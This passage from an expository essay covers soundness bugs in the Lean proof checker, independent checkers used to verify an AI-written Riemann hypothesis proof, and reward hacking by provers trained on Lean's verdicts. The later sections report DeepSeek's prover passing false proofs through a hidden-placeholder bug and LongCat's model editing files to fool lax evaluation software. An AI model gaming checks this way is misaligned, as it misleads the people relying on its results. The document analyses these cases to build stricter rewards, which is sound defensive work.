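The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classes three of the six defects as soundness problems and one as a possible soundness problem. The other two were not known to let anyone prove a false statement. Only one of the six could affect someone who checked a proof with comparator and the official kernel.

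De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August, about what its title calls the "kernel soundness bug hunt". The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more ways to prove `False`, all of which Selsam reported after using OpenAI's internal models:

- **Stored comparisons.** To save time, the kernel stored its answers about which expressions are equal. Its test for equality is incomplete, so it might recognize that a equals b and that b equals c without being able to recognize that a equals c. The store filled in such missing links, which made some answers depend on what the kernel had compared earlier.
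- **A wrong "no".** At one point the kernel has to decide whether an expression is a statement or some other kind of object. When it couldn't tell, it answered "no" instead of rejecting the expression, and this switched off a safeguard.
- **An overflowing counter.** Lean's runtime counts how many places are using each object in memory. A large enough count overflowed, and the runtime could then release memory that the kernel still needed. The exploit worked only on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory.

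A bug outside the kernel can be just as misleading to someone reading the screen. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean's editor displaying blue ticks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The security company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of reviewing code. The bug was in a low-level function that cuts pieces out of text, and affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

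### Smaller kernels or more checkers

Paulson published his response to the Collatz case on 30 July, before most of these results were known. He blames the design of systems like Lean. Robin Milner showed half a century ago that a proof assistant doesn't need to store proofs. In his design, a theorem is a protected kind of data that only the kernel's rules of inference can create, so every theorem must have come from valid steps. HOL Light and Isabelle work this way. Lean keeps the whole proof as well, partly so that another program can recheck it.

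Paulson thinks the stored proofs take up a lot of memory and have brought little benefit. He was "not aware of a single instance" in which an independent checker had found a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

He also argues that the systems that store proofs have large kernels, because their designers build in features that could be derived from simpler ones. Inductive definitions, which build up a collection from a starting point, are an example. We can describe the even numbers by saying that 0 is even and that n + 2 is even whenever n is. Lean's kernel has its own rules for definitions of this kind. Isabelle instead starts from an operation on sets,

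F(S) = {0} ∪ {n + 2 : n ∈ S},

and proves that there is a smallest set S for which F(S) = S. That set is the even numbers, and their familiar properties follow as theorems. If the code that carries out this construction has a mistake, the construction may fail, but the kernel still checks every step and no false theorem results. Paulson calls this "honest toil", borrowing a phrase from Bertrand Russell, and admits that it is tedious work.

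Two days later, de Moura drew the opposite conclusion from the same case. He wrote that checking with an independent kernel "still works", because the false proof had needed a different bug in each of two programs. The six new mistakes that nanoda had caught that week also supported his view.

The table lists five defects that mattered for people checking proofs from untrusted sources. For each defect, it gives nanoda's response to a false proof that used it.

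| Defect | Release with the fix | Nanoda's response |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a nested definition | 28 July | An older version accepted it because of a separate bug |
| Failure to recognize that a type might be a statement | 10 August | Rejected it |
| Stored comparisons | 14 September | Rejected it |
| A wrong "no" | 14 September | Accepted it |
| An overflowing counter | 14 September | Not affected, because it doesn't use Lean's runtime |

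An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have given the right answer in four of the five cases. This is a good argument for independent checkers and the kind of example Paulson had not seen, although people found these bugs by looking for them and no mathematician had relied on the false proofs. The wrong "no" is more worrying than the Collatz case, where a false proof had to combine two different bugs. Here one proof got past both programs without combining bugs, which shows that two people who write checkers separately can still make the same mistake.

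Paulson's point about size also has some support. Several of the fixes in July and August concerned nested definitions, and even Breitner, who thinks the theory behind them is sound, says the code involves "some hairy bookkeeping". But the runtime bug had nothing to do with Lean's large set of rules, and small kernels also depend on the software they run on. Mark Adams had shown this by exploiting HOL Light's programming language to get a false lemma accepted.

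De Moura and Paulson agree that one solution is to prove the checker itself correct. Paulson calls Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, the "ultimate" choice for anyone whose main concern is soundness.

### Checkers with a consistency proof

Breitner started on a similar safeguard for Lean on 30 July, while on a sabbatical before the birth of his first child. He first asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its own steps in set theory. Write [e] for the set-theoretic object that a Lean expression e stands for. Whenever the checker decided that e had type t, it would also have to prove that

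[e] ∈ [t],

and whenever it treated e and e′ as equal, it would have to prove that [e] = [e′]. After a few weeks this checker could handle a large part of Mathlib, but producing all the extra proofs made it too slow for practical use.

A by-product of the work was lean-inductive-models, a tool that builds Lean's inductive definitions out of a few basic ones and proves that they obey the expected rules. This is close to the honest toil that Paulson recommends, though it happens outside the kernel. The tool also rejected both false proofs that an OpenAI agent had made using the stored-comparisons bug.

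A single proof covers everything that Breitner's next checker, con-leche, could accept, so the checker doesn't have to justify each step as it runs. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, where types are sets and their terms are elements of those sets. In this model, `False` is the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, that proof would correspond to an element of the empty set, which is impossible.

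Claude wrote both con-leche and its consistency proof, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner. The checker can verify all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight processor threads, and it executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The consistency proof has to assume that set theory, or something like it, is consistent, because Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. It also relies on the official Lean kernel, which checked it. Using a kernel with a history of bugs to verify its replacement is somewhat circular. This isn't a serious problem in practice, because a flawed proof would have to exploit an undiscovered bug to pass, and the known bugs could hardly be triggered by accident.

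The proof does not cover Lean's compiler or runtime, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so a false proof that got past one program would probably fail in the other. But running both gives no extra protection against a mistake in the theory they share.

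Size also limits the use of external checkers. De Moura mentions one Lean project with more than 50 million lines of code and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the current way of exporting proofs to external checkers will not scale that far, and that Lean needs a more compact file format and a way to recheck only what has changed.

### Rechecking the Riemann hypothesis

The new checkers soon had an important proof to check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The hypothesis is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function is either a negative even integer or has real part ½.

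Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines, and nobody had studied it the way number theorists had studied Wiles's, so at first the case for believing it depended almost entirely on the checkers. Lean 4.33.1, the version that compiled it, still had the text-handling bug that Trail of Bits had used for its false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran checks that day with help from Claude Code. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 of the proof's modules compiled and passed the official kernel, and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. He also exported the proof to a file of about 62 GB. The file contains only data, so no malicious program hidden in the Lean code could run while another checker read it.

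Nanoda accepted the exported proof in just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, and also confirmed that the theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it. Lean4lean accepted every module, but five with long calculations passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps.

The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest Lean release could not check the proof because it used one kind of definition that they did not yet support. They returned no verdict, which is a safe way to fail, since a guess could let a false proof through. Sutherland used a newer development version of con-leche instead.

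The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file, and con-ron and several other independent checkers had also accepted it. At 62 GB for 17 million lines, a billion-line library would produce a file of more than 3 terabytes, which illustrates de Moura's concern about scale.

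This is much stronger evidence than the double check that the Collatz "disproof" passed in July. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to get past several separately written kernels, including two whose algorithm has a consistency proof. It would also have to get past versions released after people had spent months using AI to attack the kernels.

### Whether a soundness bug has undone a formalization

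No one has reported that a soundness bug invalidated the formal proof of the odd order theorem, the Kepler conjecture, the liquid theorem or Fermat's Last Theorem. Apart from deliberate demonstrations like the one by Trail of Bits, the Collatz "disproof" is the only well-known result here that a checker accepted and people later had to reject because of such a bug. Kumar's proof seems to have been a demonstration too, since Lean's developers credit him with discovering the bug.

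Con-leche's later check of Mathlib, the library most modern Lean projects build on, makes it very unlikely that Mathlib depends on a kernel bug. The evidence for Fermat is slightly less complete. Comparator and nanoda accepted Claude's proof in August, before the release that fixed the wrong "no", and nanoda had that bug too, so these two checks can't strictly rule out that the proof depends on it. However, the exploit needed a deliberately constructed input, and Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

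Mistakes in formal statements have caused far more trouble than bugs in proof checkers, even among people who were trying to get the statement right. A soundness bug is potentially much worse, because it can make any statement provable, but an honest mathematician is very unlikely to run into one. For people formalizing their own work, the wrong models and axioms that Paulson remarked on long ago are still the more likely problem. Someone who receives a proof from an unknown source has more reason to worry about the kernel, and can now recheck the proof with several other kernels.

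## What happens when models are trained on a proof checker's verdict

In training, every proof comes from a model that nobody can vouch for, and there are far too many proofs for anyone to read. The model that Ren and colleagues trained wrote 8,192 candidate proofs per round. A program accepts or rejects each proof, and training makes the model produce more like the accepted ones. A weakness in this program that would never trouble a mathematician can therefore affect what the model learns.

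### From a statement to a score

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup. A separate model first translates mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean statements. The model in training receives a statement, reasons about it at length and writes a proof between two markers. A program extracts the proof and runs Lean on it. If the proof doesn't compile, the program adds Lean's error messages to the text and the model tries again. Most of the reward depends on whether the proof compiles, and a second part, about a fifth as large, is for using the right format.

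Ji and colleagues trained each model only on statements that it proved in one to four of eight attempts. This left about 3,800 statements for one model and 1,700 for another.

Some developers add to the basic pass-or-fail reward. Kim and Yun also gave credit for individual tactics, but only up to the first one that failed, because everything after it builds on an invalid step. Early in training, Ren and colleagues penalized proofs that left out lemmas from the model's own plan. Ji and colleagues tried a more detailed reward based on Lean's feedback, but it didn't work well, and they went back to pass or fail.

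The kernel does only one step of this process. The program around it assembles the file, starts a particular version of Lean, sets a time limit, reads Lean's messages and turns them into a number. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the kernel the "trust boundary". If the kernel has accepted a proof, the formal statement follows, but people have to check everything before and after that step in some other way. For example, a program may assume that if Lean printed no error, the kernel accepted the theorem. That is nearly always true, but in 2025 it turned out to be false in at least one case.

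### DeepSeek's thirteen extra problems

Ren and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters, and tested both on PutnamBench, a collection of problems from an American competition for undergraduates. The large model solved 49 of 658 problems. Unexpectedly, the small model solved 13 that the large one had not, which brought the total to 62. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", Ren and colleagues reported that the small model often used an unusual technique involving the sizes of sets, which was absent from the large model's proofs. They thought this technique explained the extra solutions.

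Lean users were suspicious almost immediately, as a 1 May discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) shows. One proof that Ren and colleagues had printed was about an n × n table in which every entry is 1 or −1. Any two rows are orthogonal, which means that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives 0. The problem is to show that if a rows and b columns meet only in 1s, then ab is at most n. The small model's proof never uses orthogonality, but the claim is false without it. In a 2 × 2 table of 1s, for example, ab can be 4 while n is 2.

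The proof had passed because of a bug outside Lean's kernel. At the crucial step, the model had used a command that searches for a suitable lemma and can leave a hidden placeholder behind. Lean normally warns about placeholders, but the technique with set sizes also caused a particular kind of error, which made Lean drop the theorem before it reached the kernel, without printing the warning. Because the scoring program received no warning, it counted the problem as solved.

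Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0. In the Zulip Chat Archive discussion, Jason Rute wanted DeepSeek to recheck every proof behind its published scores, not just the known bad one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues later identified at least three invalid proofs, two from PutnamBench and one from miniF2F, an easier set of competition problems.

Vamshi and Yang (2026) made a more thorough count in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*. They ran the small DeepSeek model on PutnamBench themselves, using a version of Lean that still had the bug. For every proof that compiled, they had Lean list the axioms it depended on, which exposes any hidden placeholder. They compared independent attempts with a guided search, which uses Lean's verdicts on earlier attempts to decide what to try next.

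| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the axiom check | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Making four times as many independent attempts added one real solution and four false ones. The guided search found more of both. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the false solutions to the search, and each row comes from a single run, so small differences may be chance. But in all four rows, between 31% and 44% of the apparent solutions were false.

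Ammanamanchi and colleagues go further than the evidence when they conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Vamshi and Yang ran the same check on two other provers trained with Lean's verdicts, Goedel-Prover-V2 and a Kimina model, and found no false proofs. They also found none by the DeepSeek model on miniF2F or two sets of physics problems. A model can only learn to use a loophole it comes across, and the Goedel and Kimina models may never have come across this one.

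The large benchmarks also contain flaws that let a prover pass without either cheating or proving the intended result. An automatic search by Ammanamanchi and colleagues flagged 199 uses of axioms or placeholders in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with DeepSeek-Prover-V2. A prover may be able to cite such an axiom instead of proving anything. Misstated problems can also be easy to pass. According to the Zulip Chat Archive, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved a wrongly formalized miniF2F problem by deriving a contradiction from it. Thomas Zhu suggested that the model might have learned in training to recognize such mistakes. One example can't establish this, since any capable prover might notice a contradiction without that training.

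### LongCat's editable files

The DeepSeek case came to light only after the model's release. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, the Meituan LongCat team (2026) describes catching a model as it learned to cheat. Meituan is a Chinese technology company, and its prover has 560 billion parameters.

The model earned the reward if the file compiled and the theorem at the end was the one it had been given. It could change everything else in the file, which was reasonable because long proofs need helper lemmas and sometimes extra definitions. But the surrounding text can also change how Lean interprets the theorem or add unproved assumptions, which can make the task trivial even when the theorem's wording looks the same.

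Around step 80 of training, the pass rate jumped. The team found that the model was exploiting gaps in the open-source evaluation software. They wrote a program that breaks each Lean file into its grammatical parts, compares it with the original statement and looks for known ways to cheat. They then resumed training from step 80 with the repaired reward.

The team compared two versions of the model by having each write proofs for the same 1,024 training problems. One had continued training to step 100 with the faulty reward, and the other had reached step 96 with the repaired reward.

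| Proofs that pass | Hacking model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| … and the theorem is unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| … and the file has no known form of cheating | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The hacking model gets a nearly perfect score under the original reward, but 713 of its 999 passing proofs (71%) fail the new check. The repaired model scores much lower under the original reward but produces 74% more proofs that pass all three checks. The original reward therefore exaggerated how good the models were and ranked them in the wrong order.

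The repair was incomplete. Of the repaired model's 702 proofs that would have passed the old check, 203 still fail the new one. Training had resumed after the cheating had begun, and 16 more steps may not have been enough to remove it. The new program also checks for known tricks, so it could miss a new one. The table doesn't include the model at step 80, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the hacking model getting worse and how much from the repaired model getting better.

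Nothing in the team's account suggests a fault in Lean's kernel. The kernel can check a file correctly even when the file no longer states the original problem.

### Why rare false passes can matter

A checker that almost never accepts a bad proof sounds like a safe basis for a reward. Whether it is safe also depends on how often the model finds a good proof. Suppose that a share s of all attempts are real proofs, and that another share f pass without being real proofs. Among the attempts that pass, the sound share is

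s / (s + f).

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves. Each row assumes 100,000 attempts.

| Invented case | s | f | Real proofs | False passes | Sound share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manageable problems | 2% | 0.01% | 2,000 | 10 | 99.5% |
| Very hard problems | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Statements with no proof | 0 | 0.01% | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Manageable problems, after the model has learned a trick | 2% | 2% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 50% |

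The checker is equally good in the first three rows, which differ only in the problems. The ten false passes hardly matter on manageable problems, but on very hard ones most passes are false. If a statement has no proof, perhaps because someone formalized it wrongly, every pass is false.

Vamshi and Yang's results from independent attempts show a similar pattern in real data, although they count solved problems instead of attempts. After the first 32 independent attempts, further attempts by the small DeepSeek model correctly solved few of the remaining problems, and 4 of the 5 solutions they added were false. The guided search kept finding real solutions, but 8 of the 17 it added were false.

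The last row shows how training differs from the human projects. Contributors to Flyspeck or the Liquid Tensor Experiment wanted the theorem to be true and would have been embarrassed by a false pass. The share of false passes, f, was therefore tiny, and nothing was pushing it up, although Adams pointed out that Flyspeck's cash bounties gave contributors some reason to cheat. Training makes whatever passes more likely, so once a trick has produced a false pass, f can rise.

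The usual way of calculating rewards makes this worse. Like Ren and colleagues, Ji and colleagues subtract the average score for the same problem. They then divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. If a share m of the attempts pass, then each passing attempt gets a weight of

√((1 − m) / m).

Ji and colleagues used groups of 24 attempts. A passing attempt has a weight of 1 if 12 attempts pass, and about 4.8 if it is the only one that passes. Training therefore reinforces a single success on a hard problem most strongly. This makes sense when the success is real, but a single success is also most likely to be false on hard problems.

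Ji and colleagues chose problems the model can sometimes solve, which helps with this. It removes most of the problems where s is close to zero, and a pass rate of one in eight gives a weight of only about 2.6. However, they used Lean's verdict to select the problems, so a misstated problem that the model can exploit once in eight attempts would also be selected.

If the new check is right about which proofs are real, LongCat's hacking model had an s of 27.9% and an f of 69.6% under the original reward, which gives a sound share of 29%. The repaired model's sound share would have been 71%.

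Newer models find real proofs much more often. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public proving service that uses an open-weight model with no special training for the task. The service proved 670 of 672 PutnamBench problems at an average price of $0.17 each. About a year and a half earlier, DeepSeek's prover had proved 49. When a model succeeds this often, rare false passes make up a very small share of all passes. But developers have little reason to keep training on problems that a model can already solve. If they move on to research problems, s may again be very small, and for an open conjecture nobody knows whether a proof exists.

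### Whether models go looking for bugs

As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit Lean bugs without being asked to, only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. This seems at first to conflict with the DeepSeek and LongCat results.

Breitner was responding to the worry that an agent with a difficult theorem to prove might decide to hunt for a bug instead. Neither case clearly involves such a decision. The LongCat team blame the evaluation software, which accepted files it should have rejected, so the model didn't need a bug in Lean. DeepSeek's small model did rely on a bug in Lean, and nobody had asked it to, so it is strictly an exception to Breitner's remark. But the model was working in a mode where it writes the proof without reasoning first, so it had no opportunity to investigate Lean. It probably once produced the pattern that triggers the bug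 by accident, the proof passed, and training made the pattern more common. This is a guess about the training run, but it would explain why the larger model didn't have the same habit.

Reward hacking therefore needs only many attempts and a program that sometimes gives a point for the wrong thing. The model doesn't have to intend anything. People outside the company rarely see it happen. Breitner mostly sees finished agents and the proofs they submit, whereas LongCat's model learned to cheat during training, and the public knows about it because the team published the episode.

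His observation is still good news for people who use today's agents to prove theorems, but it is weaker evidence about future training runs. The bug hunt of August 2026 showed that AI models can find kernel bugs when asked to. If a reward depended on a single kernel with such a bug, a capable enough model might find the bug by trial and error.

### Building a stricter reward

Most of the failures so far had fairly simple remedies. The most basic is to have someone other than the prover set the statement to be proved. The scoring program then has to compare the theorem in the finished file with the original, including every definition it uses. LongCat's original check covered the theorem but not the code around it. Comparator does the full comparison, starting from a challenge file that the prover can't change. SafeVerify, another tool from the Lean community, compares a compiled submission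 with a compiled reference file in much the same way.

A second remedy is to check the axioms behind every accepted proof. Searching the text for `sorry` is not enough, because the placeholders in DeepSeek's proofs never appeared in the text. Vamshi and Yang's check found them by using Lean to list the axioms each finished theorem depended on. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend changing how benchmarks mark unsolved problems. If a problem file uses `sorry`, Lean lets other proofs use the statement, so a prover might cite it instead of proving it. The command `proof_wanted` records the statement without letting proofs use it.

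Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend comparator, but say it doesn't address the bug behind DeepSeek's proofs. That seems too pessimistic, because comparator exports the finished proof and has a kernel check it separately, and a theorem that Lean had silently dropped would have no proof to export.

Isolation keeps the model away from the program that scores it. In EUREKA, each agent works in its own container with no internet access, and can see only its copy of the project and a version of Mathlib it can't alter. The final check runs outside the container, where Comparator receives only the submitted file and rebuilds it in a fresh copy of the original project, so any other changes the agent made to its workspace have no effect.

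The remaining risk is a bug in the kernel. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture could have passed comparator with the official kernel, so a second kernel is worth running. Developers could use a fast check for most proofs in a training run and use the second kernel to recheck only a random sample, along with any proof of a problem the model had never solved before. The selection argument suggests that these first successes are the proofs most likely to be false.

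A sudden jump in the pass rate is also a useful warning, and it alerted the LongCat team, but it appears only if a trick spreads quickly. DeepSeek's small model gained just 13 problems, and its developers had an innocent explanation for the gain.

Even together, these measures can't establish that the formal statement is the intended one. *ProofGate*, an audit of published proofs by DeepSeek and Kimina models, therefore tests this separately from whether the proof is genuine, and also tests whether the problem is vacuous. People can't read every statement in a training run that uses thousands of machine-translated ones. The LongCat team used a language model to discard translations that changed the meaning of a problem. The reward for a proof may therefore depend partly on a language model's judgement, even though Lean checks every proof.

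### Compared with a model that grades proofs

The main alternative is to have a language model read an informal proof and grade it. This avoids the translation problem because the grader can compare the proof with the original question. It also works in areas of mathematics where Lean lacks the definitions. But the grader, like a human referee, can accept a wrong argument that looks plausible, and training on its grades may then teach a model to write plausible arguments instead of correct ones.

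Checking proofs in Lean takes time, so *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) tested trained graders that predict Lean's verdict. Two of the weaker graders failed when they supplied the reward. By step 250 of training, one was accepting 74.1% of invalid proofs and the other 99.6%. A combined system, in which Lean still decided about 43% of the cases, raised the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt by 8.4 percentage points. These graders were judging Lean code, and the two that failed were weak, so a leading model that reads informal proofs might be far more reliable.

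Vamshi and Yang provide a second comparison, though they used the grades to guide a search rather than train a model. A language model scored each proposed step of a proof plan from 0 to 100. With the DeepSeek model and 32 attempts per problem, a search using only these scores solved 73.7% of miniF2F, slightly less than the 75.2% that independent attempts solved. Adding Lean's verdicts to the search raised its success rate to 77.1%. Goedel-Prover-V2 showed the same pattern.

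Another advantage of a proof reward is that people can correct it precisely. Once the LongCat team knew what the model was doing, they could write a rule against it and count the false proofs. Anyone who has kept the old proofs can run a stricter check on them years later. A language model's grades have no such fixed standard, and a better grader may only give different grades from the first one.

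Lean doesn't check the reasoning that comes before a proof. Ren and colleagues give an example in which their model must find all integers 1 < p < q < r such that (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1. In one case, the model's written plan reaches the equation 4qr − 12q − 12r + 14 = 0 and incorrectly rewrites it as (2q − 3)(2r − 3) = 23 instead of (2q − 6)(2r − 6) = 22. The model's conclusion that this case has no solutions is still true. A careful grader would take off marks for the mistake, but it doesn't affect a reward based on Lean's verdict as long as the Lean code that follows is valid. Training on that verdict therefore does not directly teach a model to explain its proofs correctly.

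A proof reward also does not directly encourage a model to solve a wider range of problems. In the experiment with trained graders, using Lean alone as the reward increased the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt, but reduced the share it could solve within 32 attempts. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve, but its attempts seem to have become less varied.

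Neither kind of reward measures insight. Ren and colleagues also print a proof that cos(π/7) − cos(2π/7) + cos(3π/7) = ½, which includes several steps proving that a number is equal to itself. If Lean accepts this proof, it earns the same reward of 1 as a short argument that shows why the identity holds. A language model could score proofs for elegance, but it would be predicting what people find elegant. Importance is even harder to score, because it depends on what other mathematicians later do with a theorem. Scholze cared about the liquid theorem because so much else would depend on it, and a grader could not learn that from the text of its proof.
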